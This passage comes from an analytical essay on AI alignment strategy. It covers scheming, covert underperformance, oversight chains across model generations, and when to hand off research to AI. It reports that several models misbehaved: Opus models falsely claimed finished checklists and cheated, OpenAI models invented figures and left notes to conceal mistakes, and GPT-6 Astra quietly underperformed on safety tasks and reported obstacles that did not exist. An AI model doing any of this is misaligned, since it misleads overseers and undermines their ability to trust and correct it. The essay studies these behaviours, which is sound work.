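But the designs may not stay similar. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, thought it likely that before AI research is fully automated, developers would adopt models whose reasoning or memory people can't read. If they did, he would worry much more about scheming.

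If scheming arises, developers might find and remove it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried a version of this in 2025. They measured "covert actions", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, and tested training methods to reduce them. But according to The Decoder, the models showed signs of knowing they were being tested, so it was unclear how much of the improvement was real. The measure also can't distinguish scheming from other motives, because an agent that hides a mistake to look competent has taken a covert action too.

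The remaining hope is to get useful work from AIs that are scheming. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would prefer almost any other plan. Developers would have to check the work well enough to rule out sabotage, overcome sandbagging, and prevent the AIs from escaping, manipulating staff, or doing anything else dangerous. He thinks developers should do this only for a short time, and use the research to make sure later systems aren't scheming.

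Barnett and Gillen doubt that developers could get good research from a schemer by training it to match results people had already found, in the hope that it would treat a new question as another test. This training requires many finished pieces of research with clear right answers, and choosing a research direction has no such answer. They also expect sabotage to be much easier than good research. A schemer could recommend a direction it knew was useless, or design experiments that made the direction look promising. If the work failed, people could not infer much from the failure, because honest researchers reach dead ends too.

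Carlsmith largely agrees about where the plan is weakest. He is more hopeful about getting experiments and formal proofs from AIs that may be scheming than about getting conceptual research from them.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to avoid the problem by building an AI that doesn't pursue goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would produce several theories to explain the available data and assign each a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want people to use it for ordinary science, checking the actions of riskier AI agents, and research on how to build more powerful systems safely.

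Current chatbots learn partly by imitating what people write, which includes lies. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and infer why. The sentence might be true, or its author might have had a reason to mislead. A researcher could then ask for the probability that a claim is true, separately from how often people make it.

An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If it predicts a bank's collapse, the prediction may cause one. A system that learned to make its predictions come true would have acquired something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

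- The training objective would depend only on a fixed set of data, so nothing that happened in the world as a result of an answer could improve the score.
- The system would keep no memory from one question to the next.
- People could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes self-fulfilling predictions.
- The system would favour short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a hidden goal that took 10 bits to describe would make a theory 2^10, or 1,024, times less likely.

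The last safeguard depends on how well the theories fit the data. If the theory with the hidden goal made the observed data 2,000 times more probable, it would still rank higher. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden goal to make predictions worse, but they say the threat needs more research.

Whether such a system could do research is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that good predictions are enough to design experiments, since people can ask which experiment would most reduce their uncertainty. But research usually takes many steps, each depending on earlier results. If a program automatically fed results back to the system and asked for the next step, the two together would be an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Asking for a plan of action could also bring back some of the risks.

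People would therefore have to stay involved. Barnett and Gillen argued a year earlier, about human-directed AI in general, that this makes hard research much slower, because people must understand the problem well enough to decide what the AI should learn next. If they do whatever the AI recommends, the AI is directing the research.

The time needed for human approval would depend on the work. In the experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, agents tried about 150 methods per problem in two days. If a person spent 20 minutes approving each method, that would add 50 hours per problem, which a small team could manage. It would be unworkable for a company running tens of thousands of agents. A Scientist AI may be more useful for judging research than for producing it, because a judge doesn't need to carry out long projects.

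### Overselling and cheating

Plenty of evidence suggests that current systems are motivated to appear successful. Greenblatt based his account mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately said that it hadn't. He then required agents to print a statement that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, and they sometimes printed it when it was false.

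On another project, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score and asked another agent to combine their approaches. One approach was blatant cheating. The agent that combined them knew this but didn't say so until he asked. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task.

He doesn't think this was deliberate sabotage. He thinks it happened because developers reward models for work that looks good to graders, which on hard-to-check tasks teaches them to make work look good. The models' readiness to confess fits this explanation, because an agent with a secret plan would have more reason to keep denying it.

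This is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year on work like his. But he expected it to continue on tasks where experts disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work, which is true of much of the interpretation in alignment research.

Developers' tests, including those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that Bowkis and colleagues cite, also show a good deal of cheating. According to Greenblatt, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. The tests may not be comparable, and all three models predate OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

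In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models from the previous six months. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that could not find some earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and attributed them to a real source. Another needed a web page to cite for its answer, so it uploaded the answer and cited the upload. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*, some models also wrote notes telling later versions of themselves to conceal mistakes. Any of these would be serious misconduct in a human researcher. Most look like attempts to finish a task or avoid blame. The notes are more worrying because they show some planning to keep the deception going.

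OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, which suggests that newer models aren't always more honest. That OpenAI noticed is some evidence that testing works, but a higher rate of deception doesn't show why the model was deceptive.

Greenblatt also explains how a habit of looking good could lead to scheming. Developers keep models that score well in training and behave well in use. A model could do both by gaming its training and hiding the habit everywhere else, and a schemer would have a reason to do this.

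### Tests for sabotage

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The models often openly refused to help with certain projects, such as research that would reduce models' autonomy. The institute found initial evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage the work.

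The models did little better than chance when the institute asked them to tell its simulated sessions from records of real use. This makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they recognised a test. However, the institute still had some concerns about that possibility, and it tried only a limited set of situations.

UK AISI later improved the tests and extended them to four other Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. By November, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* had reported that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, though some covertly underperform.

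### Astra's hidden underperformance

The clearest case of covert underperformance involves GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that it was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety projects, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then advanced quickly with a different model.

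IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI test of Astra. The company prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI used a hidden list of requirements to measure how much of the work Astra did. Astra met 16% of the requirements on the capabilities tasks and 10% on the safety tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both kinds of task.

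OpenAI then removed different groups of attempts to see what explained the gap:

| Attempts left in the comparison | Gap between capabilities and safety tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without those where the written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

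The last row suggests that Astra did less when something about a task troubled it, though the doubts may not have been the cause. The gap also grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful. In Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's Marcus Williams offers the simple explanation that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Safety research often involves building things that look harmful, such as a model that evades monitoring.

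OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that its written reasoning didn't reveal. The gap appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. One automatic grader had rated secret underperformance higher than open refusal or full compliance. OpenAI has not established whether this caused the problem.

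Astra's behaviour doesn't fit neatly under any of the three motives. Astra didn't make an honest effort, but there is no sign that it had a hidden plan, and a model that wanted above all to look successful would probably have done more of the work. Its behaviour still harmed research, mainly safety work, in much the same way as sandbagging would, and developers who looked only for schemers would have missed it.

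Reading Astra's reasoning would also have failed to reveal most of the gap. After OpenAI excluded open refusals, the gap was 5 points, and removing every case where the reasoning stated a decision to hold back reduced it by only 0.3 points. In everyday use at the company, Astra's reasoning contained such a decision in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The paired tests suggest that these low rates leave out most of the problem.

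### What evidence would justify trust

Paired tasks are a good way to look for underperformance because researchers don't have to guess the motive, but the comparison needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 490 independent requirements under each description. Detecting a fall from 16% to 15% would take about 20,500. A schemer that spoiled only a few important results might cause an even smaller drop.

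The tests also work only if the model doesn't recognise them. Transformer, a news site, reports that Astra mentions being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests of the model much less informative. Evidence from real work would be more convincing, and developers could gather it by giving some research tasks to two unrelated models and investigating wherever one does much worse, as OpenAI's researcher did by accident.

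A model's written reasoning is still useful, but people can't treat it as a complete record. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning when told to, although it broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can hide misbehavior, a clean record is weaker evidence that it rarely misbehaves than it would be for a less capable model.

Developers can test whether a model is withholding ability by training it further on the task and seeing whether it suddenly improves. Barnett and Gillen point out that the result may be hard to interpret, because an improvement could mean that the model had been holding back or that it had just learned the skill, and no improvement could mean that the training was too weak. A very large gain from very few examples would be the most suspicious result.

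Tools that show what a model is aiming at would provide the most direct evidence. Barnett and Gillen don't expect to have them in time, but they agree that a fully transparent AI would be much easier to control. Researchers could test such tools by asking auditors to sort a mix of ordinary models, models trained to seek good grades and models trained to pursue a secret goal, without telling them which is which. If the auditors often mistook the models with secret goals for ordinary ones, developers would have little reason to rely on the tools. A good result would be less conclusive, because a deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed unnoticed.

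## Whether each AI generation can vouch for the next

Once developers are satisfied that one agent isn't scheming, they will soon want to replace it with a more capable one, and they will have to ask the same question about that one. In bootstrapping, each agent helps to assess its successor. The hope is that this process can eventually assess systems that people could never have assessed on their own.

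### What each link needs

Each link needs a trustworthy agent and a small gap in ability. The assessment must also be right the first time, because developers act on it by giving the new agent real work, including work on the next assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, whoever assesses it must check whether it is scheming and also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An honest agent could fail the second requirement, for instance by basing its conclusions on concepts that neither people nor older agents can follow.

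### The arithmetic of ten links

Suppose that an agent that passes its assessment still has a 3% chance of being misaligned, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reassurance in ten links is:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

To keep the total below 1%, developers would need assessments that were wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Nobody knows the real error rate, so the 3% is only an illustration, but it shows how much the total depends on the way errors combine along the chain.

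| Errors in the assessments | Chance of at least one uncorrected error in ten links |
|---|---|
| 3% at each link, all independent | 26% |
| 3% at each link, always from one shared flaw | 3% |
| 3% at each link, with a 2% chance of a flaw shared by all ten and the rest independent | 12% |
| 3% at the first link, rising by one point at each later link | 54% |
| 3% at the first link, halving at each later link | 6% |
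| 3% at each link, but the next check finds half the errors in time | 15% |

Shared errors lower the total risk that at least one assessment is wrong, because ten assessments with the same flaw are either all sound or all wrong. But they also make recovery much harder, since a later check with the same flaw will miss the earlier mistake.

The 15% in the last row is probably too low. It is correct only if checks work equally well after a misaligned agent has passed one, even though that agent would help carry out the next. If the agent could always hide the mistake, the figure would go back to 26%. Developers could guard against this by having an older agent or another company's model repeat the check.

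### Whether errors grow or shrink along the chain

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to grow, which is that more capable agents produce more complicated work and can be misaligned in more ways. Assessors then have more to test for, and the testing is harder. The risk could therefore rise even if each agent were only slightly more capable than the last.

Clymer hopes that if alignment slips a little between generations, the agents will notice and repair it. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the edge after a large one. He says he doesn't know whether real agents would behave like this.

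Ryan Greenblatt develops a similar idea, the "Basin of Good Deference", in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. An agent is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach. If he is right, the chain might resemble the row in the table where the risk halves at each link. No experiment has yet measured whether the risk rises or falls from one link to the next.

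One commenter on Clymer's post compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government. Clymer replied that the people at the start would not control the agents at the end, who could do harm if they wanted to. Each agent would keep its successor under control during short tasks, then trust it to build the next one. The plan therefore depends on the successor behaving as well when it builds an agent as it did in the short tasks, but a scheming successor would have a strong incentive to behave well until it was trusted to build the next agent.

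### When an assessment finds scheming

The commenters also disagreed about what developers should do if a check catches a scheming agent. Developers could train the agent until the warning signs disappear, but this may only teach it to hide them. One commenter proposed that developers instead discard the agent, train a new one by a different method, and check again.

Suppose half of all training attempts produce a schemer, and the check catches 97% of schemers without ever rejecting a safe agent. About 3% of the agents that pass will be schemers, no matter how many attempts the developers make. If 90% of attempts produce a schemer, the figure rises to 21%, and a chain of ten links would fail about 90% of the time. Selection therefore works only if the training methods are already fairly good.

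It also works less well if developers learn from each rejection which methods pass the check, because they may then drift towards methods that hide scheming. Another commenter doubted that developers could tell whether they had made an agent safer or only lost the ability to detect its scheming. Clymer agreed that this kind of trial and error was difficult and required constant suspicion, but thought that careful experiments could make progress. For example, developers could train against one detection tool and use another to test whether the scheming had gone.

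### How well weaker models oversee stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads two opposing arguments and tries to choose the true side.
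- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for hidden behaviour that the opponent has put in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while another model narrates.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should therefore win about one game in eleven. The researchers rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often a chain of Guards would succeed if the final system's general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's. Even with the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.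 The Debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

The estimates fell further for stronger final systems. But in every game except Backdoor Code, general ability improved the Guards more than the Houdinis. In Debate, the judges got better while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, which suggests that developers can design oversight so that greater ability helps the overseer more. Even in Backdoor Code, the stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but no better at hiding it.

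In the formula, the chance that oversight succeeds also depends on the size of the steps. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability because spotting trouble is easier than hiding it. If developers go straight to the final system, oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With two equal steps the chance is 25%, and with four it is 33%. With eight it falls to 27%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the overseer has no such advantage, extra steps don't help.

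These figures aren't forecasts for a real chain. Engels and colleagues tested each step separately and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. The researchers told the opponents to be deceptive, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. A developer could combine many kinds of checks instead of relying on one game. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a chain will work simply because each overseer is almost as capable as the system it oversees.

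Engels and colleagues also suggest describing repeated oversight by its half-life, the time after which the chance of an unbroken record has fallen to 50%. If p is the risk at each link, the half-life in links is:

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If each link has an independent 3% risk of failure, the chance that the whole chain holds falls to about half after 23 links. A company that produced a new generation every three months would reach that point in under six years.

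### A trial with two Claude models

Chen and colleagues have come closest to testing a link between generations with production models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already received some training on examples relevant to alignment, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gave the released model.

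Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. It could write training data but not invent new training methods. After each attempt, an audit with Petri scored the model's behaviour. The researchers rejected attempts that made any kind of misbehaviour significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was in a test.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues point out that published training pipelines for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data, though they are meant to improve much more than these ten behaviours.

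This is good evidence that a model can help train a somewhat more capable one, at least when people have chosen what to measure, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the link. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. The released model had probably not been trained to improve that score, which would make the two figures look closer than they should.

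The gap in ability was also tiny. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. A real chain would have to work across many such gaps, and developers would not have a finished version of the next model to compare with.

Most importantly, Sonnet 5 never had to judge whether Opus 4.8 was scheming, weigh conflicting evidence or recommend a release. To test whether it can vouch for a stronger model, researchers could give it several versions of one, some with a hidden goal, and ask which are safe. They could then train the versions it approved to help assess a still stronger model, and see whether Sonnet 5's mistakes carried over.

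### Conditions for hand-off

As the chain gets longer, people contribute less to each assessment, until hand-off. Clymer doesn't expect a clear moment when this happens, so a company could reach hand-off without deciding to. He imagines agents completing 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of work, while a person still presses the button to approve releases. Reviewing each task for even 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers.

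Clymer would accept hand-off on two conditions, both of which compare the agents with the people they would replace. The agents must be more capable in every respect that matters for the job, and they must be more trustworthy, so that they remain at least as safe as people until the job is done. He expects trust to be harder to establish and offers four arguments that developers could combine:

- The agents are roughly aligned, aren't pretending to be, and will keep checking one another for changes.
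- Even if they are misaligned, the agents check one another in such a way that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do harm.
- Agents have already done so much research under human supervision on whether to hand off that more of it would be unlikely to change the answer.
- The agents have reasons to behave well, such as rewards for reporting misaligned colleagues.

The checks and rewards work best if the agents don't all fail in the same way, which is hard to ensure when many of them are copies of one model. Clymer recognises this and suggests training them in different ways. Another weakness of the argument from alignment is that it assumes agents that can keep themselves safe at one stage will also manage it at the next. This is the claim that the ball in the bowl illustrates, and it needs separate evidence.

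The comparison with people also sets a rather low standard. Clymer says he is asking whether hand-off is safer than continued human oversight, not whether it is safe. Agents might be more reliable than tired, overworked reviewers and still be too dangerous to rely on, in which case stopping would be better than relying on either.

Greenblatt's later proposal is mainly for a company running out of time, and he would much rather have more time for safety work. He recommends deferring to agents only slightly more capable than the job requires, probably around the level of the best human experts. Weaker agents are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He sees little to gain by waiting for more capable ones, because even human-level agents might work more than 30 times as fast as people. The slow part would be the months people need to prepare.

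He assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by other means. Even then, he doesn't think behavioural tests would provide high assurance, because the agents would take on projects too large and risky to try even once in advance. He tentatively guesses that agents with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had about a month's lead over other dangers. But much of the difficulty is in giving them that start.

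Weaker agents may be easier to trust, but they would need excellent judgement on questions where nobody can tell them whether they are right. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had poor judgement even on ordinary research questions. A contributor to *AI 2040*, a scenario about the future of AI, favours mostly handing off to AIs at a late stage, but concedes that making them philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go further and give AIs most high-stakes decisions, though only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested.

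### The danger of early success

If the first few links seem to go well, developers may conclude that the method works and check the later ones less carefully. If each link has a 3% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten links is 26%. If developers relax their checks after the fifth link and the risk doubles to 6% for each of the remaining five, that chance rises to 37%.

A short record of success can't justify relaxing the checks. Five safe generations in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 45% per generation. That calculation assumes people would notice a failure, but a scheming agent might behave well for several generations. And if the early assessments share a flaw that matters only for more capable agents, the success of early generations is almost no evidence that later ones will be safe.

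Greenblatt worries about a different mistake, in which a company might keep postponing hand-off because it sounds frightening, while building more and more capable systems. He thinks this could be worse than handing off earlier to weaker ones. This is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't lower the standard of evidence for handing off. A company that isn't ready to hand off could also stop making its systems more capable.

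### What would justify the last step

The most direct evidence would be a blind test in which the agents had to distinguish stronger models with hidden goals from safe ones, without help from people. To show with 95% confidence that the agents miss no more than 3% of the dangerous models, they would need to catch 99 out of 99. Researchers should repeat the test with larger gaps in ability between the agents and the models they judge. If the catch rate falls as the gap grows, the results would show how much stronger each generation can safely be than the last.

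Researchers could also test a whole chain of older models that people have since learned a lot about. The oldest model would help assess its successor using only what developers knew at the time, that successor would help assess the next, and so on. Comparing the verdicts with what people later found out would show whether mistakes accumulate or later models correct them. Engels and colleagues left this question open because they tested steps separately. However, none of the older models could have caused a catastrophe, so the test would miss any misbehaviour that begins only when a catastrophe becomes possible.

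Developers would also need evidence that human reviewers rarely catch mistakes the agents miss. To get it, they could have people keep reviewing a random sample of the agents' conclusions, including some with planted errors. Removing the reviewers would do little harm if the agents caught nearly all of the planted errors and people almost never found one that the agents had missed, but it would be too early if people kept finding serious mistakes.

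Finally, requiring assessors from different developers to agree would help. In the earlier example, where half of all training attempts produce a schemer, suppose two assessors each catch 97% of schemers and their mistakes are independent. Fewer than one in a thousand of the agents that both approve would be schemers, and the risk over ten links would fall from 26% to about 1%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the second assessor would add nothing. Developers would therefore have to measure how often both miss the same planted problem.
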